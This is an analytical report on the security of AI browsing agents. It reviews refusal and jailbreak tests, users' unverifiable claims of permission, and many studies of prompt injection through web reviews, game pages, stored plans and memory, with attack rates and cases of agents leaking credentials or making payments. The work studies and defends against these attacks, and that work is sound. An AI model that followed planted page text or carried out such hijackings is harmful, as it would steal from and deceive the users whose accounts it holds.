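Another test in the same system card shows that refusals can block harmful tasks that a model has much of the ability to carry out. Anthropic placed models in a simulated social media environment and told them to run influence campaigns, one to discourage voting and one to inflame social divisions. The fully trained models refused. A version of Opus 5 with less training against harmful requests earned median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 for carrying out the two campaigns, though Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction.

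#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, is better than its predecessors at recognising harm in agent requests and avoiding harmful actions. The test behind this claim scores the model's actions as well as its final answer, so an agent that apologised after sending a fraudulent email would not pass. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra handles requests such as planning a violent attack or committing fraud more safely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

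OpenAI also tested Astra on jailbreaks written by other models, covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, which helps show whether Astra can resist attackers it wasn't trained against. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on these fixed prompts. Earlier models refused less often, which OpenAI expected because it had directed the attackers to defeat earlier GPT models. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the improvement.

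A harder test used adaptive attackers, which could read Astra's replies and change their approach over several turns. For a given number of attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Even a model that withstood 99% of independent attempts would withstand 100 in a row only about 37% of the time. OpenAI found that Astra also did better than the company's earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training. In a related test, Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override instructions from the system or the developer, although such an override need not involve anything harmful.

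#### Why these figures cannot be compared with BrowserART's

GPT-4o attempted 74 out of 100 harmful tasks in one test, and Opus 5 failed to refuse 6.25% of tasks in another. The tests differ too much to conclude from these figures that misuse has fallen by more than nine tenths.

BrowserART and Anthropic's evaluation use different tasks, and the same model will refuse less often when more of the requests are borderline. The settings also differ, since BrowserART's agents worked in a browser through OpenHands, while Anthropic's could use a whole computer through Anthropic's own tools. Chiang and colleagues showed that changing the software around a model can considerably change how often it refuses.

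BrowserART also uses a different measure from Anthropic, counting how often agents attempt the harmful task, while Anthropic counts how often they refuse. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because an agent can refuse in words and then act, or accept a task and do nothing harmful. OpenAI scores the safety of the whole response, so a model can pass by helping with the harmless part of a request. OpenAI built its agent test from difficult real conversations, and warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use.

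BrowserART's highest figures come from requests that people rewrote to get past a refusal. Anthropic describes its 112 tasks only as harmful, so they are most comparable to BrowserART's direct requests. But BrowserART's results showed that how an agent handles a direct request may be weak evidence of how it handles a rewritten one.

The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is sounder because it used the same tasks and conditions for both models. It supports the conclusion that Anthropic's refusal training for agents improved between the two releases. Finding out how far the gap between chat and browser has closed would require running paired requests like BrowserART's on current models.

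These results also come from models tested without a product's full protections, which can make a large difference. In September, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in long conversations about child safety. The model responded appropriately throughout 84% of them with no system prompt, and throughout all of them with the default instructions of Anthropic's chat service. The test didn't cover browser tasks, but an agent's instructions could plausibly have a similar effect there. Results also become outdated quickly. Anthropic had already released two newer models by 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

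### When the user claims to have permission

Refusal training works best when the request itself reveals the harm, as many of BrowserART's tasks do. For tasks about security flaws, the researchers included only those with a hostile purpose, because they consider it legitimate to look for flaws in order to fix them. An agent that read such a request carefully had enough information to decline.

A user might ask an agent to test a hotel's booking site for security flaws and say that the hotel hired them. The agent would be helping with routine security work if the claim is true, but helping someone prepare a break-in if it is false. Anthropic's set of permitted requests for its coding agent includes testing websites for vulnerabilities, so a model that refused all such work would fail many honest users.

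The agent usually can't verify the user's intentions. An honest consultant and a thief can type the same sentence, and if the rest of the context is also the same, the agent can't tell them apart. More training can change how often it complies, but it can't make the agent comply only when the consultant asks.

What the model can do is weigh the likely consequences. Let *q* be the share of people making the claim who are honest, *B* the benefit of helping an honest user, and *H* the harm of helping a dishonest one. Helping does more good than harm on average only if

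*qB* > (1 − *q*)*H*, or equivalently *q* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If helping a dishonest user does 30 times as much harm as helping an honest one does good, the agent should help only when more than about 97% of the people making the claim are honest. At 95%, it should refuse, even though nearly everyone it turns away is telling the truth. The same claim might be enough for a request that could do little damage. Over time, a claim that reliably persuades agents will attract dishonest users, which lowers the share of people making it who are honest.

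Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and models do not apply such a rule consistently. An agent in *Agents of Chaos* kept rejecting false claims of authority, but those claims came from someone other than its owner. Here the claim comes from the user, whom an agent should normally believe.

Anthropic's policy experts reviewed conversations with Claude Mythos 5.1 and found it "somewhat more susceptible" than Mythos 5 to explanations that made a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist after the user described the exercise as academic or historical. It sometimes helped before establishing the user's intent, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says these patterns were not widespread. The tests took place in chat, so they don't measure how often browsing agents do this, but an agent that accepts a false explanation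 early in a task may act on it for many steps.

Developers can reduce the problem by relying on evidence other than the user's word. Opus 5's safeguards let it look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but block it from doing so in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic drew this line because attackers more often work from compiled programs. The system can check which kind of material it has been given, so a false claim of permission does not change the result. The rule is still imperfect, because some people with bad intentions have the source code and some people with only the compiled program mean no harm.

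A browsing agent may have similar evidence. If the user is signed in to the hotel's site as its administrator, their claim to work for the hotel is more believable. The login still doesn't prove the claim, because people share and steal accounts.

Asking the user to confirm an action gives no protection when the user's own goal is harmful, because a user who intends fraud will approve. OpenAI trains Astra to ask for approval before certain messages and purchases, which helps when the agent has misunderstood a request or when an outsider has interfered.

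The provider is in a better position to check, because it can learn things about a user that are not in the conversation. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Claude Mythos 5.2 for legitimate work in those fields have to apply through a verification programme. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

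With these measures, the provider judges whether a user is genuine, so the model doesn't have to rely on the user's claim. But a genuine security firm may still lack permission to test a particular hotel's website, and the provider's checks don't cover people who run an agent with an open-weight model on their own computers.

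## When a web page replaces the user's goal

When a web page hijacks an agent, the instructions on the page often include nothing the model was trained to refuse, so the outcome depends largely on how the model treats those few sentences.

### The stages of a hijacking

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, divide a hijacking into four stages: injection, perception, interpretation and execution. (They are a different team from the one that wrote *Agents of Chaos*.)

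Suppose the agent looking for a hotel in Porto has reached step 4, the hotel's own page. Some weeks earlier, an outsider posted a guest review there containing instructions for AI agents. This injection required only the access any guest has. In the perception stage, the framework passes the page, including the review, to the model.

The goal changes at the interpretation stage, when the model treats the review's text as an instruction and revises its plan. In the execution stage, the agent carries out the new plan with whatever access the user has given it. If the user has signed in to the booking site, the agent might open the account page and send the user's home address to the outsider. It may then book the room as asked, so the user sees only a normal confirmation.

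Ordinary browser security does little to stop this. Browser makers designed it mainly to contain harmful code, and a hijacking doesn't need any. The browser treats the agent as a trusted party, so the booking site receives what looks like a normal request from a signed-in customer.

For a single planted text, the chance of harm is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(read) × P(start | read) × P(finish | start)

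An attack through a web page succeeds only if the agent comes across the outsider's text, starts on the outsider's goal and achieves it. Studies measure different parts of this sequence, which partly explains why their percentages vary so much. Most of them put the text where the agent will probably find it, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would come across such text in ordinary browsing.

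A goal that an outsider puts in a web page can replace the user's goal, so that the agent drops its task. The agent can also mistake it for a step in the user's task. Or the goal can enter the agent's plan or memory and affect its behaviour after the agent leaves the page. These cases overlap, because text meant to replace the user's goal is often presented as related to it.

### Goals that replace the user's

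Li, Zhou and colleagues tested two commercial products in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (February 2025): Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a whole desktop, and MultiOn, which worked through a browser extension. The user made a mundane request, such as finding a product to buy. The agent then came across text the researchers had put on Reddit, which led it to a website they controlled.

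Anthropic's agent gave away the user's card number and address in all 10 trials of one test, downloaded and ran an unknown file in all 10 trials of a second, and sent a fraudulent email to one of the user's contacts in all 10 trials of a third. MultiOn went offline before the researchers could record its rates.

These trials began with the agent already at the forum post, so they don't account for the chance that it would never have found the post. There were also only ten trials, and an attack that works 74% of the time would succeed in all ten about 5% of the time. The researchers had also put the private details, such as a card number, in the agent's system prompt, and an agent without those details couldn't have revealed them.

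When Li and colleagues gave the agent the malicious site's address directly, the card theft failed in all ten trials. They conclude that the agent trusted what it reached through an established platform. That may be right, but going straight to the site also removed the forum post's instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of trust.

#### Starting on a goal and completing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) argues that many earlier tests gave the attacker too much power. An attacker who controls a shop's checkout page, for example, can collect card numbers without hijacking the agent. Other tests counted an attack as successful if the agent merely printed a harmless phrase.

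WASP uses working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker can write posts, comments and reports of problems, but cannot change the rest of the page. WASP includes 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the email address on the user's account. It pairs each goal with two easy user tasks, such as leaving a comment, and delivers each pair in two ways, for a total of 84 tests.

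The study scores the attack in two ways. GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had turned away from the user's goal. Code checked the website's final state to see whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. The table converts some of the published rates into counts out of 84.

| Agent's model | Started on the attacker's goal | Achieved the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
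|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 72 | 14 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 5 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 | 3 | 51 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank page text lowest | 45 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 1 | 69 |
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its system prompt | 14 | 0 | 73 |

Depending on the set-up, agents started on the attacker's goal in about 17% to 86% of tests and achieved it in 0% to 17%. OpenAI had trained o1, like GPT-4o-mini, to give tool output the least authority, but o1 turned away from the user's goal more often than any other model. Even so, o1 achieved the attacker's goal in only about a fifth of the tests where it started on it.

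Agents often failed to complete the attacker's goals because most of these goals took several correct steps. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one of the user tasks. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the attacker's text served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, and it often got lost and clicked on something irrelevant.

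Such protection should weaken as agents improve, because deleting a project for an attacker takes the same skills as deleting one for its owner. Of the five models tested, o1 did best on ordinary tasks from the same websites and also achieved the most attacker goals, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

WASP's main figures come from tests in which the attacker knows what the user has asked for. When the attacker didn't know, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started on the attacker's goal in 32% of tests, down from 50%, with a warning in the system prompt in both cases. Real attackers will often have to guess, but the guess is easy on some pages, such as a hotel's, where most users want to book a room.

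### Goals presented as part of the user's task

An agent with a loosely worded task has to decide which steps the task requires. If the user asks for a summary of a page, and text planted on that page links to a fuller version elsewhere, following the link may seem like part of doing the task thoroughly. *Mind the Web* calls this kind of attack task-aligned injection.

To test it, the researchers built a web guide to European cities, let visitors leave comments on it, and asked four agents to do tasks such as summarising a page. The agents differed mainly in where they ran and what they could access.

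| Agent | Where it ran | What it did in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Do Browser | In the user's own browser | Joined a video meeting with the camera on, revealed a saved Facebook password, posted a false confession of theft on Twitter |
| Browser Use | In a fresh browser on the user's computer | Sent a file from the computer to an outside server |
| OpenOperator | On a remote machine | Reloaded a page until it crashed |
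| OpenAI's Operator | On a remote machine that could keep logins | Posted an embarrassing comment, left for another site, summarised the wrong city |

The study lists nine types of outcome. Five depend on access that only some agents have, such as saved logins or local files. The other four can happen to any agent: stopping early, getting trapped in a loop, being sent to another site and returning a false answer. Isolating an agent from the user's accounts therefore prevents theft but not false answers.

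The researchers report success rates of 80% to 100%, based on 20 trials for each pairing of an attack with a model. All the trials used Browser Use, so the rates do not describe the other three agents. For some of the harder outcomes, the researchers also reworded the attack slightly until it worked, so the rates are for an attacker who has had some practice.

In its displayed reasoning, Do Browser wrote that joining the meeting would help it "get a better summary". If that was its real reason, the agent was still working for the user but had misjudged what the task involved. Checking only whether an agent has abandoned its task could miss this kind of hijacking.

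Operator was harder to hijack. OpenAI had trained its model on examples of web attacks, and the product normally asked the user before submitting anything. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues found it much harder to make Operator post a comment without asking when the user had made an ordinary request for a summary. Operator did post one after the user said they were going for coffee and told it to handle the job from start to finish. The user had meant only to avoid interruptions, but the wording gave the model a reason to treat an unrequested action as already approved.

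#### An attack presented as a game

In June 2026, LayerX published a test in which the user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page and win. The puzzle rewarded plainly false answers. Its final stage served the attacker's goal by requiring the agent to fetch login credentials from the user's account on GitHub, a site for storing code.

LayerX tried this on five AI browsers (OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. All six copied the credentials and gave them to the attacker. None identified the request as a breach of its safety rules.

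According to LayerX, the agents stopped applying real-world rules once they had accepted the game's rules. A simpler explanation is that the user had asked the agent to win and the page defined what winning required, so the model may have fetched the credentials as one more step in its task. LayerX does not report testing the same demand without the game, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

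LayerX had told the vendors about the problem months earlier. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed it in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. LayerX also says that Anthropic tried to fix its extension but failed. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) cites LayerX for all of these responses and says that the magazine had contacted the vendors itself.

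LayerX has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells what it calls an AI and browser security platform, and the network company Akamai is acquiring it. Its report doesn't give the number of trials, so "all six" means that the attack worked at least once on each product. LayerX had put the credentials in a plain text file for the test. The user also had to send the agent to a malicious page and ask it to play, which is less common than asking it to read reviews. Even so, the test shows that the attack could work on products from six companies.

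### Who bears the harm

A success rate does not show who is harmed. If a planted review sends the agent to a different hotel at the same price, the user may lose nothing, but the hotel it would otherwise have booked loses a booking, and the booking site's rankings become less trustworthy. StakeBench, the shopping test by Wang and colleagues, classifies attacks by whether they harm the user, a seller or the platform that runs the shop.

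The researchers tested two agents, Browser Use and NanoBrowser, each with two models. NanoBrowser divides the work between a planning module and a navigation module, while Browser Use runs a single loop. The test set has 264 attack cases, and each agent ran every case three times with each model, for a total of 3,168 runs. The attack came from content in the shop in 1,872 runs and altered the user's input directly in the rest.

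The table covers the attacks from shop content. Its last column counts runs in which the agent looped or otherwise behaved erratically.

| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted | Irregular run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 3.85% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 9.83% |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 4.91% |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 28.85% |

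Changing the model from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in Browser Use. A model's rate in one framework is therefore a poor predictor of its rate in another.

Attacks on sellers succeeded most often, in 60% of runs with NanoBrowser and 57% with Browser Use. They also disrupted the user's task in more than a third of runs. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time with either agent but disrupted the task in only about 19% of runs. Wang and colleagues use the term "stealthy parasitism" for attacks that succeed while the user's task still gets done. Inducing an unwanted purchase and getting the agent to write a biased review fitted this description especially well, and a user who checks only whether the order arrived would notice neither.

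The study also describes nearly all the other attacks as harming the platform as a by-product. This follows partly from its definitions, which count every content-based attack on a user or seller as also harming the platform in at least one way. That classification is reasonable, since a false notice that appears to come from the shop undermines the shop's authority, but the runs did not test it.

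#### What made the attacks more likely to succeed

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker's goal resembled the user's. In one set of purchase attacks, the attacker promoted a product from either the category the user wanted or a different one. Attacks on Browser Use succeeded 71% of the time when the category was the same and 31% when it was different. For NanoBrowser, the rates were 79% and 28%. These results support the concern in *Mind the Web* that agents are bad at noticing changes that stay close to the task.

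In another experiment, the attack on Browser Use succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started at the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it started at the planted text. The researchers attribute the difference to runs in which the agent failed before reaching the text. If the agent was equally susceptible in both settings, it reached the text in about 73% of the runs from the home page (0.708 / 0.972 ≈ 0.73). An agent better at navigating the shop would have reached the text more often. WASP found that incompetence protects the user after the agent reads the text, and in this experiment it also protected the user before that point.

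StakeBench's success rates are much higher than WASP's completion rates, although both measures require the agent to carry out the attacker's aim. Better agents may explain some of the gap, but the tasks also differ. Buying a suggested product is easier than transferring a software project to a new owner, and closer to what a shopper's agent is already doing.

GPT-5 judged the runs, even though it was also one of the models tested. Human reviewers checked half the runs and agreed with GPT-5 about 91% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded. The study tested the agents on one imitation shop, without added defences, and both models now have successors, so its rates do not describe current products.

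### Goals that outlast the page

In all these cases, the agent read the outsider's text and acted on it during the same task. Agents also keep plans and notes, and a goal that gets into either can continue to affect the agent after it leaves the page.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, write an agent's context at time *t* as:

*c<sub>t</sub>* = (*p<sub>t</sub>*, *d<sub>t</sub>*, *k*, *h<sub>t</sub>*)

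Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the user's prompt, *d<sub>t</sub>* is outside data such as the current page, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the stored history. An ordinary injection changes *d<sub>t</sub>*, which the next page may replace, while a corrupted memory changes *h<sub>t</sub>*, which the agent treats as its own record. Some agents also keep a plan *P*, a list of steps they consult throughout the task.

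The tests covered two agents, Browser Use and Agent-E, both running mainly on GPT-4o. Agent-E has a separate planner. The attacker tried to make the agent send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site while it carried out 45 ordinary web tasks. Without defences, attacks through web pages and attacks on stored context both succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then added instructions telling the agents to treat page content as data and not to misuse their tools. In Agent-E, this sharply reduced the success of attacks through pages. The warning about page content does not cover text in the agent's own plan, and the most effective attacks on stored context still succeeded in 46% of cases with Agent-E and 63% with Browser Use.

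Agent-E was also much easier to steer on opinion questions than on factual ones. Altered plans that fitted the topic changed its answer in 71 of 75 runs on opinion questions and 14 of 75 on factual ones. An agent can check a false population figure against a web page, but it will find little online to disprove a claim about which hotel is the most charming.

Patlan and colleagues changed the stored context themselves, so their experiment shows what an agent does with a corrupted plan but doesn't measure how easily a web page could corrupt one. Earlier, some of the same researchers used prompts to corrupt an agent's memory in ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency, and redirected later payments.

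#### From one session to the next

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a goal introduced in one session carries over to the next. In the first session, the agent reads outside material that contains an unauthorised rule, and the researchers check whether the rule has entered its memory. They then remove the material and start a new session with an ordinary task. In one example, an imported note gives a company name to use in future expense reports. After the note is removed, the user asks for a routine summary, and the agent names that company as the payee.

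The tests used OpenClaw and the coding agent Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once a rule from outside material had entered memory, the agents followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the combination of agent and model. The agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no sign of erratic behaviour in an average of 56% of later sessions.

Those figures exclude all cases where the agent failed to store the rule. The first session also made storage likely, because the user's task asked the agent to adopt a working convention and the researchers could follow up once if it hadn't. Neither product is primarily a browsing agent.

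A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to browsing. Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, looked at images from imitation shopping pages, some of which contained a request to favour one seller in future. In a later session without the images, it favoured that seller in 40% of all cases where it had seen the request, counting those where it had stored nothing. The rate was 2.5% after images without the request.

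Agents still followed many of their stored rules several sessions later. In a separate test with Claude Code and GPT-5, the agent followed 70% of its stored rules when tested immediately and 60% after four unrelated sessions. With Gemini, the share fell from 62.5% to 50%. Users would have needed to find and remove the rule in the agent's memory, because deleting the original page would have left it there.

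A manipulated post seems to influence an agent less when the agent encounters it among harmless ones. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested whether false information that OpenClaw read while running in the background affected later sessions. It did in up to 75.6% of runs when the researchers pointed the agent at one manipulated post. When the post was one among many harmless ones, the average was at most 17.8% without web search. In the financial test, the agent saved the false content in 60% of runs but acted on it in a later session in 33.3%, and in 20% when it could search the web.

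## Why a changed goal matters more in an autonomous agent

A planted review that misleads a chatbot produces a bad recommendation, which the user can still ignore, but the same review may cause a browsing agent to book the wrong hotel. The argument that a changed goal is worse in an agent than in a chatbot has four premises: the agent acts with the user's accounts and permissions, one changed goal affects many of its later actions, nobody watches every step, and many agents can read the same page. Each premise is true of some agents and tasks, and the argument is weaker where one fails.

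### The agent uses the user's accounts

A chatbot without tools can only produce text, so an outsider who changes its goal still needs a person to act on the answer. An agent that is signed in to the user's email and shopping accounts can act by itself, and the sites treat its actions as the user's. Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that "the impact scales with AI privilege". Sewani considers a browser AI low-risk if it can only summarise pages.

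A flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome shows how much access one agent can have. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could fake a user's click and start one of Claude's built-in tasks. Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The attack used no prompt injection, so it doesn't show how easily text can hijack an agent. But an outsider who hijacked this agent with text might reach the same accounts.

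The main difference between a chatbot and an autonomous agent is that the agent can act without waiting for a person to do so. A chatbot's answer can still do serious damage if the user acts on it, for instance by signing in to a fake banking site that the chatbot recommended. An agent with no logins or means of payment gives an attacker little to steal, although it can still return false answers.

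### One change steers many later actions

An agent's goal affects every action it chooses until the task ends, and the agent also uses the goal to check its own work. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (Herd, 2023) describes this process in AutoGPT, an early agent framework. The user entered a top-level goal, and the framework had the model divide it into subgoals. After each attempt at a subgoal, the framework called the model again to judge whether the subgoal was complete, then retried it or moved on.

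Such checks help an honest user because an agent that detects a failed form submission can try again. They also help the outsider after a hijacking. If the agent is trying to send the user's address to a stranger and the first email bounces, it may treat the subgoal as unfinished and look for another way.

Agents do not always keep a goal, though, whoever supplied it. Herd notes that AutoGPT often got sidetracked or stuck in loops, and in the WASP tests GPT-4o sometimes returned to the user's task after starting on the attacker's. Herd suggests putting long-term goals back into the model's context to prevent distraction. Repeating the user's request might also return a hijacked agent to the user's task. But if the attacker has corrupted the agent's stored plan, repeating that plan would keep the agent pursuing the attacker's goal.

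This premise matters less when a single payment or email can do the damage, because the danger then comes almost entirely from the agent's access.

### Nobody watches every step

People use agents partly so that they don't have to watch. Claude's extension has an "Act without asking" mode. Constantin reports that Manifold raised its rating of the flaw from high to critical for users who had turned this mode on, because Claude then reads their data silently. Some attacks may not need a user to be present. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an outsider may be able to influence a model without any direct input from the user.

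The existence of a mode does not show how many people use it, and a product can require approval for payments even if the user watches nothing else. Occasional checks also help more against longer hijackings, which can do more damage but give the user more chances to stop them. Suppose a user looks at one step in five, at random, and recognises any harmful step they see. A hijacking with one harmful action would escape notice 80% of the time, but one with ten would escape only about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11).

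### One page can reach many agents

A page takes the same effort to write whether one agent reads it or a million do. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a single malicious page can influence models across many users and systems, including search engines, customer-support bots and security scanners.

Thousands of agents may run on the same model in the same framework, so text that hijacks one of them will probably hijack many others doing similar work. Phishing emails also reach millions of people, but people differ from one another more than agents do. The similarity among agents also helps defenders, because a provider that retrains its model or blocks a page protects all its users at once, which no one can do for everyone who might believe a phishing email.

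The premises reinforce one another. If *N* agents are working on tasks that could lead them to a planted text, the expected total loss is

*N* × P(harm) × *L*

where P(harm) is again the chance that the text leads an agent to achieve the outsider's goal, and *L* is the average loss when that happens. Access to accounts raises *L*, a widely visited page raises *N*, and a lack of supervision raises P(harm). Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any of them keeps the total small. A page that a million agents could find will cost users little money if hardly any of those agents can spend it.

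### Attempts found on the web

In April 2026, Google published a survey of prompt injections on the public web. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages from the English-speaking web. Software first searched for pages containing well-known kinds of injection phrase. Most of the matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Gemini was then used to classify each passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the surrounding text, and people reviewed the results.

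Most of the real injections were pranks, experiments or attempts by site owners to control how AI systems treated their pages. Some owners wanted better summaries or recommendations for their businesses, while others wanted to keep AI systems away. One site tried to send agents to a page that would never finish loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete a user's files, though it thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work.

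Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so this could mean a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive leaves out most social media, where outsiders can easily post. Google searched for well-known phrases, which is more likely to find unskilled attackers than skilled ones, so its conclusion that attackers showed little sophistication may reflect the search method.

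In March 2026, Unit 42 published 12 examples from its own monitoring, with a breakdown of what the planted text was meant to achieve. The table shows the most common aims.

| Aim of the planted text | Unit 42's severity rating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce irrelevant output | Low | 28.6% |
| Destroy data | Critical | 14.2% |
| Get harmful content past an AI moderator | High | 9.5% |
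| Stop the AI from processing the page | Medium | 8.1% |
| Get the AI to recommend a malicious site | High | 8.1% |
| Make an unauthorised payment | High | 6.2% |

Unit 42 reports two figures for getting past a moderator, 5.5% in its chart and 9.5% in its text. It has little information about which attempts succeed, so it rates severity by the harm the text would cause if it worked. For example, one website contained a hidden command to delete a database, which Unit 42 rates as critical whether or not any agent obeyed it.

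Some of the examples were clearly attempts to make money. One pair of sites tried to have agents send $5,000 to an account the attackers controlled. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military" glasses with hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The page contained 24 separate attempts. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against a live ad-checking system.

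### Whether the attempts caused losses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by another security company, Zscaler, describes two further campaigns. In one, a page posed as software documentation, and its author used keywords to raise it in search results. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence as the fix for an error, so that an agent on a programming task might treat the payment as a routine step. In the other, attackers imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to get AI systems to recommend the fake site as the official one.

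Zscaler tested both pages on an agent it had built, using 26 different models. For the payment scam, the agent had a browser, payment tools and no spending limit, but it ran in an isolated environment with no real money. It made the payment when running on four of the models: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini.

No model accepted the fake DeBank site when the official site was also available for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it had other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was the only source.

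Zscaler's tests show only that some models were susceptible, because Zscaler ran its own agent on the real pages and no user lost anything. Zscaler nevertheless says the tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report does not support that statement. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated".

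Zscaler checked the cryptocurrency wallet named on the scam page. According to SC Media, the wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the page requested. This suggests that nobody had paid the fee in cryptocurrency, but the page also accepted cards, and those payments would not appear in the wallet. Even a payment of the right amount would not prove that an agent had made it, because the page offered the same fake licence to human programmers.

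Google, Unit 42 and Zscaler all found attempts to hijack agents, but none of them traces a loss to a hijacked agent. Their findings also overlap. A running-shoe site that Zscaler links to the payment scam is among Unit 42's 12 examples, so adding the two lists would count it twice.

Some losses could go unnoticed. A company that scans web pages can find planted text without seeing what visiting agents do, and a user may overlook a $3 charge. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small amounts to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits, but his suspicion isn't evidence that losses occurred. Large thefts from many users would be harder to miss, so the lack of documented losses in these investigations is better evidence against large losses than against small ones.

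### Why criminals might not bother

Criminals already have cheaper methods that work on people. To make money from hijacked agents, they need agents that find a malicious page, run on a susceptible model and can pay without asking the user.

Zscaler's test allows a rough estimate of what the payment scam could earn. If all 26 models were equally common among visiting agents and every agent could pay freely, the attackers would earn about 46 cents per visit (4/26 × $3 ≈ $0.46). If only one in a hundred of those agents could pay freely, they would earn about half a cent. Google likewise explains attackers' behaviour by comparing effort with reward. Prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and the AI systems that attackers compromised often could not carry out harmful actions reliably.

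However, attackers can target people and agents at the same time. The payment scam did this with one page, and adding the text for agents probably took little extra work. Google also expects attacks to become cheaper as criminals automate their work with AI agents. Some attackers care more about a particular victim than about average earnings, and for them one agent with access to the right executive's mailbox could be worth more than thousands of $3 payments.

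The objection explains well why attempts have been crude, but it gives less reason to expect them to stay crude. It also does not reduce the damage a successful attack could do.

### Whether agents can finish the job

Another objection, that agents are too unreliable to complete an outsider's plan, is much weaker now than it was in 2025, when the WASP tests supported it. Current models can work through far longer tasks than the ones WASP tested, and Google considers today's systems more valuable targets because they are more capable. Some attacks also need very little skill. Buying a $3 licence, for example, takes only a few steps, which any agent useful for shopping should be able to manage.

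Better models may also be better at recognising an attack, and most of the models in Zscaler's test did not pay. A more capable agent is more likely to finish an outsider's goal once it has started, but training against injection can make it less likely to start. Users can no longer rely on the agent failing at the task, so their safety depends more on whether it accepts the outsider's goal.

Despite these objections, the argument holds for agents that can spend money or send messages without asking. It supports a claim about how much harm one hijacking can do, but the evidence from the web does not yet support a similar claim about how often such harm occurs.

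### Goals written in plain language

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One worry is that a system's goals could be hidden in its trained network, where nobody could read or edit them. Herd argued in 2023 that agents built around language models could make this problem easier. Such an agent receives its goal in plain language and does much of its reasoning in English, so a person can read what it is trying to do and correct it by writing a sentence. The person can also add a goal such as minimising harm, and Herd found that GPT-4 balanced several goals surprisingly well.

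Herd calls this approach natural language alignment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, about agents whose goals people specify in ordinary language and can read where they are stored. Herd described much of the 2023 essay as speculative and optimistic, and warned that computing costs might push developers towards systems whose core processing is not in natural language.

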